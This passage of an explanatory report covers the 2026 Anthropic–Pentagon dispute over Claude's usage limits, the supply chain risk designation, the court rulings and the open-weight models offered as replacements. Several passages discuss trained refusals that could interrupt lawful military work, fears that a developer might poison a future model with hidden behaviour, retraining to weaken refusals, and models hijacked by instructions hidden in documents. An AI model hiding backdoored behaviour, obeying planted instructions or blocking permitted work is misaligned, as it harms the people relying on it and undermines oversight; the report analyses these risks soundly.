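Amodei's main argument about weapons, as he told Michael, was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He said Anthropic based the proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the military's expertise. Anthropic also objected on principle, saying that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

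The Pentagon argued that a contractor should not be able to stop a lawful operation. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal. In a statement from the institute, senior fellow Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he said it could not expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". In his view, decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public.

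As an example, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. A commander under attack could hardly wait for a supplier to answer the phone, or plan around an answer that nobody could predict.

This is a good reason for the Pentagon not to sign such a contract, but a weaker reason to call the restrictions a veto, because Anthropic could neither see nor block a forbidden use. The company could have complained of a breach afterwards or stopped selling new models. The Pentagon could also avoid the problem by buying from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so.

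Anthropic's reliability argument is easier for a supplier to make, because a product's maker often knows best what the product cannot safely do. Its surveillance argument is harder to treat as only a contract matter, because officials can reasonably answer that if the law has not kept up with AI, Congress should change it. Still, Anthropic had no duty to sell its product for surveillance in the meantime.

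### From the January directive to the designation

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" term in every AI services contract, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general policy. Amodei argued for limits on military AI and surveillance in a long essay that month, and again in a New York Times interview on 12 February.

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the meeting in a sworn declaration, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" and that none of them had ever raised such concerns. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

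He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he threatened, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act. The designation is a formal government finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, and it bars the product's use in them. The Act lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence, and he threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

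The first threat implied that Claude was dangerous, and the second that it was essential. The second was closer to what the FBI had wanted from Apple, because it would have forced Anthropic to provide something it had refused to. Hegseth never carried out the second threat. He would have found it awkward to argue that the country needed Claude after telling Anthropic that he had many other suppliers.

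Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

President Trump responded at 3:47 p.m. the next day, apparently before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. "We don't need it, we don't want it", he wrote. Yet in the same post he threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during those six months, so the government evidently still needed Claude for a while.

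A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on non-defence work. Within hours, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, reached a deal with the Pentagon, according to AP's *Judge* (2026).

The formal designation is dated 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here". Two days earlier, he had written the four-page memorandum behind the designation, in which he called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat".

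On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days (by 1 September). Civilian agencies had already begun to follow Trump's order. The Treasury, the State Department and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, among others, cut off Claude, although none had complained about it.

Anthropic said in a statement that it had offered to keep supplying its models "at nominal cost" during the transition, with support from its engineers. It told Lin that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. It also estimated that the full set of measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from military-related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. Anthropic made these estimates for its lawsuit and had reason to stress the damage, but the government offered no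 competing figures for the losses if the measures took full effect.

### The models that took over

Claude's most important military use was probably in the Maven Smart System. Palantir, a data-analysis company, makes this software, and the military uses it in planning strikes, among other things. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that planning 1,000 strikes in a day had once taken 50 people two weeks, and that one person could now do it in four hours with AI. With a 40-hour week, the old method took

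50 people × 2 weeks × 40 hours = 4,000 hours,

or a thousand times as much labour. Sankar was advertising his own product, but even a much smaller saving would explain why the Pentagon wanted a replacement in place before it removed Claude.

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a separate system for unclassified work, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and planned to make it available to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) recounts that Claude was supposed to join later, but the dispute prevented it. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August, but they did not replace Claude, which had never been on the platform.

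| Product | Supplier | Known Pentagon use by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Maven; also GenAI.mil, as ChatGPT Mil, for planning, policy, logistics and administration |
| Grok | xAI | Maven; also GenAI.mil, under the name Starshield AI |
| Gemini | Google | GenAI.mil; Sankar also named Google among the suppliers replacing Claude |
| Nemotron | Nvidia | named by Sankar as an example of the open-weight models in use |

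On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon was nine days past its own 180-day limit on 10 September, though a court had suspended part of the designation in the meantime. On 11 October, Sankar said on television that Claude had "already been replaced" and that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

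The date Claude left Maven is less clear. Michael said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", which would mean the remaining tenth was elsewhere. Sankar gave no date. The two statements are compatible, but both men had an interest in making the switch look easy. Michael had negotiated with Anthropic and written the case against it. Palantir sells customers the ability to change models, which Sankar said was driving its commercial growth.

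The evidence on quality is also thin. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. He may well be right, but he was comparing newer models with whatever version of Claude the military had installed, and he gave no test results. AI models improve so quickly that users might have preferred a newer Claude too.

An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which at that time did not let users build agents or connect a model to their email. Claude had never been on that platform, so its removal cannot have caused the gap. The comparison suggests that a good model helps little when the software around it is restrictive.

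Michael also admitted that, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model". He must have meant for classified work, since GenAI.mil already had Gemini. He pointed out that the leading model changes every month or so, and that the military would have been badly placed if its only supplier had fallen behind. This is a sensible reason to use several suppliers. The reliance on one model also helps explain why the move took months, even though Hegseth already had other companies to turn to.

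Smaller companies also benefited. In April, *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that generals and investors were suddenly calling defence start-ups such as EdgeRunner AI and the 19-employee Smack Technologies.

It is hard to tell how far the new suppliers' terms differed from Anthropic's. Hegseth's January order required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so OpenAI, Google and xAI presumably accepted one. He also said that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which suggests they had asked for less.

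OpenAI may still have kept some limits through a "safety layer", which could lead a model to decline certain tasks even under a contract that allows every lawful use. In a message to Anthropic's staff that later leaked, Amodei wrote that OpenAI and the Pentagon had supposedly agreed on such a layer, and dismissed it as "safety theater". He wrote this about a competitor on the day it won the Pentagon's business, and he soon apologised for the tone and called the message out of date.

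### Lin's ruling in California

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had made designations under two laws. Lin heard the challenges to Trump's order, to Hegseth's ban on contractors, and to the designation under section 3252 of the military procurement code. The appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

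Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She held that it had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Her best evidence was the officials' own writing. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written in a memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

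The government answered that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. It noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and that the Pentagon had acted only after the refusal. Lin was not persuaded, because the two restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk, and the private negotiations had stayed polite.

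She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. She thought Congress meant covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, not openly insisting on a contract term.

Much of the case depended on what Anthropic could do to a model that the military was already running. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic's technical witnesses said this was impossible. The company hands over a finished model, which does not change by itself, and cannot access it afterwards. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before installing it. The government offered no evidence against this, and eventually said that real-time access was not its true concern.

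The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude, and that nobody could be sure of finding hidden behaviour in a model so large and opaque. The technical point is reasonable, because testers can try only a small part of what a model might face. But as Lin observed, it applies to every company's models. To single out Anthropic, the government had to show that the company was unusually likely to poison a model, and it offered only distrust based on the dispute itself.

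The procedure was also flawed. The law requires the defense secretary to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, and Lin found no sign that Hegseth had done either. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, as the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process normally requires.

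The government won on some points. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and dismissed some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means, as MeriTalk reported. Anthropic had never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so.

### The appeals court's ruling in Washington

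Anthropic did worse in the D.C. Circuit (No. 26-1049), where three judges refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while they considered the case. According to MeriTalk, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

On 25 September, the same three judges upheld the designation two to one, in an opinion written by Gregory Katsas and joined by Neomi Rao. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. Katsas noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

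Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail (Reuters, *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

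The two courts therefore disagreed about what behaviour counts as a risk. Lin looked for sabotage and found no reason to expect it. Katsas also worried about limits that Anthropic might build in because it believed they were right. His concern is more realistic than Michael's original warning about a remote shutdown, because a trained refusal can interrupt a task without Anthropic doing anything at the time.

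The evidence for it was mixed, though. Lin examined only one incident in detail, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It involved the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Models from other companies may also refuse unexpectedly, and the Pentagon could test for this before using any of them.

The courts also interpreted the same episode differently. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Katsas treated this as a dispute over whether the contract allowed that use. Lin noted that Anthropic had done nothing to stop it, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object.

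On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion.

The difference in scope probably mattered. Lin was also reviewing a government-wide ban and an order that cut Anthropic off from defense contractors' unrelated business. The government conceded that it had no legal basis for that order, and both measures looked much more like punishment than decisions about what the military should buy. The Washington case concerned only the Pentagon's own supply chain, where judges are most inclined to defer to the defense secretary.

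Even so, the majority's account of the motive is hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum, in which he gave Anthropic's conduct in the press as a reason for the designation. Anthropic's refusal to accept the term would explain a decision to stop buying Claude. It explains less well why the Pentagon invoked a rarely used security law when it could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement, a choice that Notice & Comment also remarked on.

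Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, taking a view close to Lin's. The judges disagreed about whether Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Henderson had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no maliciousness on Anthropic's part, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

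The two rulings concern different laws, so both can remain in effect. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but it cannot forbid those contractors to use Claude for other customers. Civilian agencies cannot carry out Trump's ban.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. No news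 of a decision had appeared by early December.

### Why the Pentagon did more than switch suppliers

In 2016 the government dropped its case once it had another supplier, and Apple suffered no penalty for refusing. Hegseth told Anthropic at the outset that he had other suppliers. If he had wanted only access to the technology, he could have let the negotiations fail, accepted Amodei's offer to help with the transition and bought from OpenAI.

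One explanation is that Claude was already in products that other companies sold to the military. The Pentagon could not have removed it from those products by changing its own supplier, and the government told Lin that ordinary purchasing rules did not deal adequately with subcontractors. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this problem and that existing rules appeared to cover it. Even if the government was right, the problem would justify keeping Claude out of military products, but not ordering contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

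In Lin's view, the government wanted to make a public example of the company, which fits what Trump and Hegseth wrote. This would also have helped the Pentagon replace Anthropic, because a severe penalty gave other developers a strong reason not to insist on the same restrictions. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all refused "any lawful use", Hegseth would have had far fewer vendors to choose from. No document shows that officials reasoned this way, but 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin that the measures threatened to discourage open debate about the technology's risks.

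The availability of other models also made the penalty less disruptive for the government. Pym's order could have forced Apple to write software, but it gave the FBI no reason to cut itself off from Apple's help. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because it expected to have working replacements within six months. The alternative suppliers weakened Anthropic's leverage without making the government less willing to use its power against the company.

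Anthropic kept some leverage. On 7 April it announced Mythos, a new model available to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. Lin cited news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos. Some officials evidently did not regard the other companies' models as a full substitute for Mythos, even while government lawyers were defending the designation.

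Congress may limit the Pentagon's ability to do this again. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defence bill under consideration in July would prohibit the government from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. The Pentagon could still buy from a company that accepts its terms.

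## Open-weight models as the outside supplier

The models that took over most of Claude's classified work are closed, so the Pentagon still depends on developers that could refuse its requests. An open-weight model would remove most of that dependence. Its developer publishes the weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers, so anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's further involvement. Unlike Azimuth, which sold the FBI the use of a tool but kept the details to itself, an open-weight developer hands over the whole product, usually without knowing who will use it.

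### What downloaded weights allow

An agency first copies the weights onto its own network. For classified work, that network has no connection to the internet, so staff have to carry the files across. The model then runs on computers the agency controls, and no prompts or answers go back to the developer.

The agency can also keep the model after a dispute with its developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that a developer cannot change or withdraw an open-weight model once someone has a copy. The developer also cannot monitor use or ban a user. It can stop publishing new versions, but the old one will still work.

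The agency can then retrain the model on its own documents for its own tasks. In June 2026, Palantir began offering US agencies a way to do this with Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open-weight models. According to *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026), agencies train the model on isolated systems and own the resulting weights.

Further training can also weaken a model's trained refusals. The Pentagon wants fewer refusals from closed models too. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) found through a freedom of information lawsuit that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", a request OpenAI could turn down.

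Some of these advantages are smaller than they look, because the Pentagon already had privacy and stability with Claude. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or alter a model once it was installed. Open weights would also have let the Pentagon keep using a model without a contract and retrain it without asking the developer.

### What a government still needs

Large models need a lot of hardware. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). If each parameter takes up one byte, which is a common compressed format, the weights alone fill

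1.1 trillion × 1 byte = 1.1 terabytes.

That is too much for one AI chip's memory, so an agency has to spread the model over several chips. Serving thousands of people takes many such groups of chips. Amazon also optimised Ergo for its own chips. TechCrunch, quoted by Slashdot, found it unclear how easily customers could initially run the model. An agency can rent the hardware from a cloud company, but it then depends on that company instead of the developer.

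The agency does avoid the cost of training the original model, which can be very high. Reflection AI, an American start-up that makes open-weight models, signed deals for $7.3 billion of computing in June and July 2026, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026).

An agency also needs engineers to install the model, connect it to the agency's data and keep it running. The official who got more done with Claude at home than on government systems blamed the software around the government's models, and open weights would not have fixed that software.

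Security review also takes time. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon spent months testing ChatGPT before approving it even for unclassified work. Open weights make part of this review easier because reviewers can examine and modify the model itself. But reviewers can't tell how a model will behave by reading its weights, so the agency also has to test it on realistic tasks. If the agency retrains the model, it has to repeat the tests without a developer to share the work.

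### What the licences permit

An open-weight model also comes with a licence that may forbid some uses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, classes these licences as unrestricted, restricted or non-commercial. It lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 as unrestricted, and Google's Gemma 4 and Meta's older Llama 2 as restricted. A restricted licence may still allow military use, so a buyer has to check the terms.

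Meta's policy for its Llama models prohibited military and espionage uses until November 2024, when Meta made an exception for US agencies and contractors working on defence and national security. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on an older Llama model despite the ban.

As far as is publicly known, the exception did not make Meta one of the Pentagon's main AI suppliers. Meta was not among the eight companies that reached agreements with the Pentagon in May 2026 to put AI on its classified networks, although contractors can use Llama without such an agreement. Meta also did not release the weights of its next major model, Muse Spark, when it launched in April 2026, though it published an open version, Muse Spark Open, in October. By then several other developers were using licences that Epoch AI classes as unrestricted, so military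 users had less need of a special exception.

A licence restricts use only weakly because the developer cannot see who runs the model. A developer that discovers a violation can sue, but US law generally lets a copyright owner claim only money from the federal government, not a court order to stop. Agencies and contractors usually follow licences anyway, so a ban on military use would still deter many of them.

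### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. It counted the time since that date as the lag for that day, and the average lag was four months.

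One example is Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, above the 150.0 of GPT-5, from August 2025, but below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached on 18 November 2025. Going by these scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. The lag then grew by a day each day until a better open-weight model appeared.

Epoch AI's main estimate is lower because it allows for uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat an earlier leader in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

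Even six months may be too low an estimate of the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Developers of closed models also hold back some of their best models, which Epoch AI cannot score.

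Governments measure the lag too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. AISI tested both Chinese models on hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two narrower comparisons from the autumn.

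| Estimate (2026) | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | best open-weight and closed models overall | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | about 8 months |
| CAISI, mid-year | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| AISI, mid-year | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September | reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
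| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Most of these figures are between four and eight months, so about six months is a reasonable overall estimate, but the gap can vary widely by task. Kimi K3 seemed to close it in July, when it beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported. On ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, it scored only 32 percent, while American frontier models averaged 76 percent, according to Forkast.

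### Ergo and its rivals

Ergo greatly improved the choice of American open-weight models. On a coding test that Amazon built from its own engineering work, Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent. According to Amazon's launch material (2026), Ergo cost an average of $1.41 a task on this test, about 10 percent less than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The table below gives results from this test and three others.

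| Model | Developer's country | Amazon's coding test | Amazon's very long tasks | DeepSWE (public coding test) | GDPval-AA (professional work) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | US | 65.4 | 20.5 | 74.2 | 86.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 58.6 | 13.1 | 77.9 | 89.0 |
| Inkling 2 Small | US | 51.3 | 6.0 | 67.3 | 88.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 44.3 | 9.7 | 69.5 | 87.4 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 39.4 | 7.5 | 59.1 | 86.7 |
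| Muse Spark Open | US | 28.1 | 1.2 | 56.6 | 86.3 |
| Beam | US | 26.4 | 0.8 | 42.0 | 81.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | US | 4.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | US | 85.3 | 60.1 | 71.3 | 90.8 |

Ergo failed 34.6 percent of tasks on Amazon's coding test, more than twice Opus 5.5's 14.7 percent. At $1.41 a task, an agency could afford to run Ergo several times on each one, but this helps only if the agency can easily recognise a correct answer. That is often possible with software but much harder with an intelligence assessment.

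The gap depends heavily on the test. Ergo beat Opus 5.5 on the public DeepSWE test but got a third of Opus 5.5's score on Amazon's private set of very long tasks. Developers may have tuned their models to the public test, or long tasks may expose weaknesses that short ones do not. On professional work, all the open-weight models except Beam and Nemotron came within five points of Opus 5.5.

Amazon designed the test on which Ergo leads the other open-weight models, and it had an interest in making Ergo look good. The results are better evidence of how far Ergo trails the closed models, because Amazon had no reason to exaggerate that gap. But Ergo beat GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, so on this coding test it was at most about seven months behind OpenAI's models.

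Mistral Large 4 is the main European alternative. It ranks in the middle of the open-weight group on coding, behind both Chinese models, but it is about level with Ergo on professional work. For a government that wants neither an American nor a Chinese supplier, it may well be good enough for office tasks.

### Why US agencies can make little use of Chinese models

Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best open-weight score on three of the four public coding tests that Amazon reports. A US agency could download it as easily as anyone else. Running it on a closed network would prevent it from sending data to China, which is the most obvious worry.

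A model can still be untrustworthy on a closed network. CAISI found security shortcomings and censorship in DeepSeek's models and warned that the models could pose national security risks. An easily hijacked model can follow instructions hidden in a document it reads, and a censored one may give an analyst a distorted account of China. GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI had tested.

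Hidden behaviour is the harder problem. The government had little reason to suspect Anthropic of poisoning a future version of Claude, but a developer under a rival state's authority is a much more plausible suspect. Retraining that developer's model might not remove behaviour that nobody has found.

The War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced its May agreements in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which promises access to AI from "across the resilient American technology stack". This leaves an opening for American open-weight companies. Capelouto and Gold (2026) note in *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* that Reflection's model, Beam, could suit governments that do not want to use Chinese models or are not allowed to.

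For US agencies, the lag therefore lasts until an acceptable supplier catches up, which may be later than when the first supplier does. Before Ergo, the gap was large, with Beam scoring 42 and Muse Spark Open 57 on DeepSWE, compared with 78 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### The Pentagon's open-weight suppliers

Nvidia and Reflection are among the eight companies whose Pentagon agreements were announced on 1 May 2026. The others are SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon's cloud division. The agreements cover networks for secret data and for the most highly classified work. The Pentagon's Emil Michael called open source "a new effort here at the department", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

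Approval came well before use. A Pentagon spokesperson said some of the companies were already on contract and others were still settling the details. The department gave no start date. A news story carried by To Vima reported that the department was now "capable of using" the companies' technology in classified settings. In July, the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) still described the integration as a plan.

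Nemotron is probably in use. Palantir's Shyam Sankar named it in October, which fits the company's June offer to run it for agencies. But Palantir was selling that service, and Sankar did not say what Nemotron was used for or how much. Nemotron also scored lowest in Amazon's comparison. The military may be using it for narrower jobs, where retraining can make up for some of its weakness. TechSpot reported in May that the Pentagon could tailor Nemotron to particular defence tasks.

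The evidence shows only that Reflection was approved. The company had not published a model when it signed its agreement. It unveiled Beam on 5 October and released the weights on 16 October, according to Marshall (2026) (*Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). No public source confirms that the military has used Beam, though classified use could easily stay secret.

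Amazon's agreement predates Ergo by seven months, and Michael described Amazon's cloud division as an infrastructure company. If Ergo's security review takes as long as ChatGPT's did, Ergo will not be ready for military use before 2027.

### Whether open weights cap a developer's leverage

Misha Laskin, Reflection's chief executive, said that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*). Laskin sells open-weight models, but his point holds for a government bargaining with a developer. Once the government has downloaded a good open-weight model, no developer can take it away. A developer that refuses to help therefore denies the government only the difference between its own model and the best one the government already has.

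For many tasks, the difference is already small. Ergo scored 86 on professional work and Opus 5.5 scored 91, so an agency that mostly drafts memos and summarises reports would lose little by switching. Open-weight models can also do some of the specialist work that governments used to buy at a high price. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used published Firefox fixes to write working exploits before the fixes reached users, at about $1,000 per exploit. The FBI reportedly paid $900,000 for its iPhone tool in 2016. The jobs are very different, because Azimuth's researchers had to find a flaw that nobody had reported, but writing an exploit has clearly become cheaper.

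The opposing view is that a model six months out of date is a poor substitute when an adversary has a current one. Michael's warning about depending on a model that had fallen behind and the National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos despite the ban both support this view. When Mythos and GPT-5.5 appeared in April, AISI measured one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and said it could not predict from its earlier results whether open-weight models would match that jump.

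Each position is right about a different kind of work. When a task has a fixed standard, such as translating a document well enough to read, the developer loses its leverage once an open-weight model meets that standard. In hacking, the standard rises as opponents improve, so each new frontier model renews its developer's leverage. Long, complex tasks are currently closer to hacking, since Ergo scored 20 on Amazon's longest tasks and Opus 5.5 scored 60.

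The Pentagon's choices support the second position for its most demanding work. It had agreements with Nvidia and Reflection from May, but it moved Claude's work mainly to ChatGPT and Grok. This evidence is limited because Beam did not exist yet and Nemotron was weak, but it suggests that rival closed models, not open-weight ones, did the most to reduce Anthropic's leverage in 2026.

Open-weight models would matter much more if every closed developer refused the same request. The government would then rely on an open model that trailed the best closed ones by about six months on many tasks, and by more on the hardest ones. It could keep using that model indefinitely, but it would catch up only if companies kept publishing better ones. Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed, which shows that companies may stop publishing their models.

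Open-weight developers may also depend on the closed models they compete with. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, according to The Decoder. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. If he is right, closed developers could slow some of their open-weight rivals by making their own models harder to distill, and the lag would grow.

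## Where the iPhone precedent fits AI models and where it does not

Writers began comparing Anthropic with Apple as soon as Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum in February 2026. The comparison fits in one important way, since in both cases the government got what it wanted from someone else. It fits less well for how the government treated each company.

### What the published comparisons predicted

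Reed Albergotti, who co-wrote the 2021 Washington Post article that identified Azimuth, was technology editor of the news site Semafor by 2026. On 24 February, the day of the ultimatum, he predicted in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (2026) that the Pentagon would most likely use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to comply. He thought this might suit both sides, because the Pentagon would be rid of the restrictions and Anthropic could save face.

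Hegseth never used the Act, and the Pentagon bought other companies' models instead. Albergotti's forecast was reasonable at the time, because a senior Pentagon official had told him that Hegseth would invoke the Act if Anthropic refused. But his analogy was a better guide than his forecast, since he recalled in the same article that the FBI had got into the phone without Apple.

A day later, in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) separated two demands the Pentagon might make. It could tell Anthropic to drop the usage restrictions from its contract, or to retrain Claude so that it no longer declined certain tasks. He thought only forced retraining resembled the Apple case, because Apple would also have had to build something it did not have, while deleting a contract term leaves the model unchanged. He thought the Act's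 broad wording somewhat favoured the government on the contract terms, but that forced retraining would be harder to defend. By default, companies may reject orders under the Act for an item they do not supply.

In 2016 the government had to show a court that it needed Apple, so it no longer had a case once the vendor unlocked the phone. The Defense Production Act, by contrast, covers contracts that the president "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". A rival model would have made an order under the Act look less reasonable, but probably would not have defeated it automatically.

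Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), three lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, began *From Clipper Chips to Claude* in 1993 with the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government designed to give its agencies access to encrypted communications. Industry and civil liberties groups opposed it, the researcher Matt Blaze found a basic flaw in 1994, and the plan had effectively ended by 1996. The lawyers saw the Anthropic dispute as a shift "from persuasion to compulsion" and wrote on 3 March that the government was invoking the Defense Production Act. In a second article six days later, Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) wrote, more accurately, that the government had threatened to invoke the act and then made the designation when Anthropic refused.

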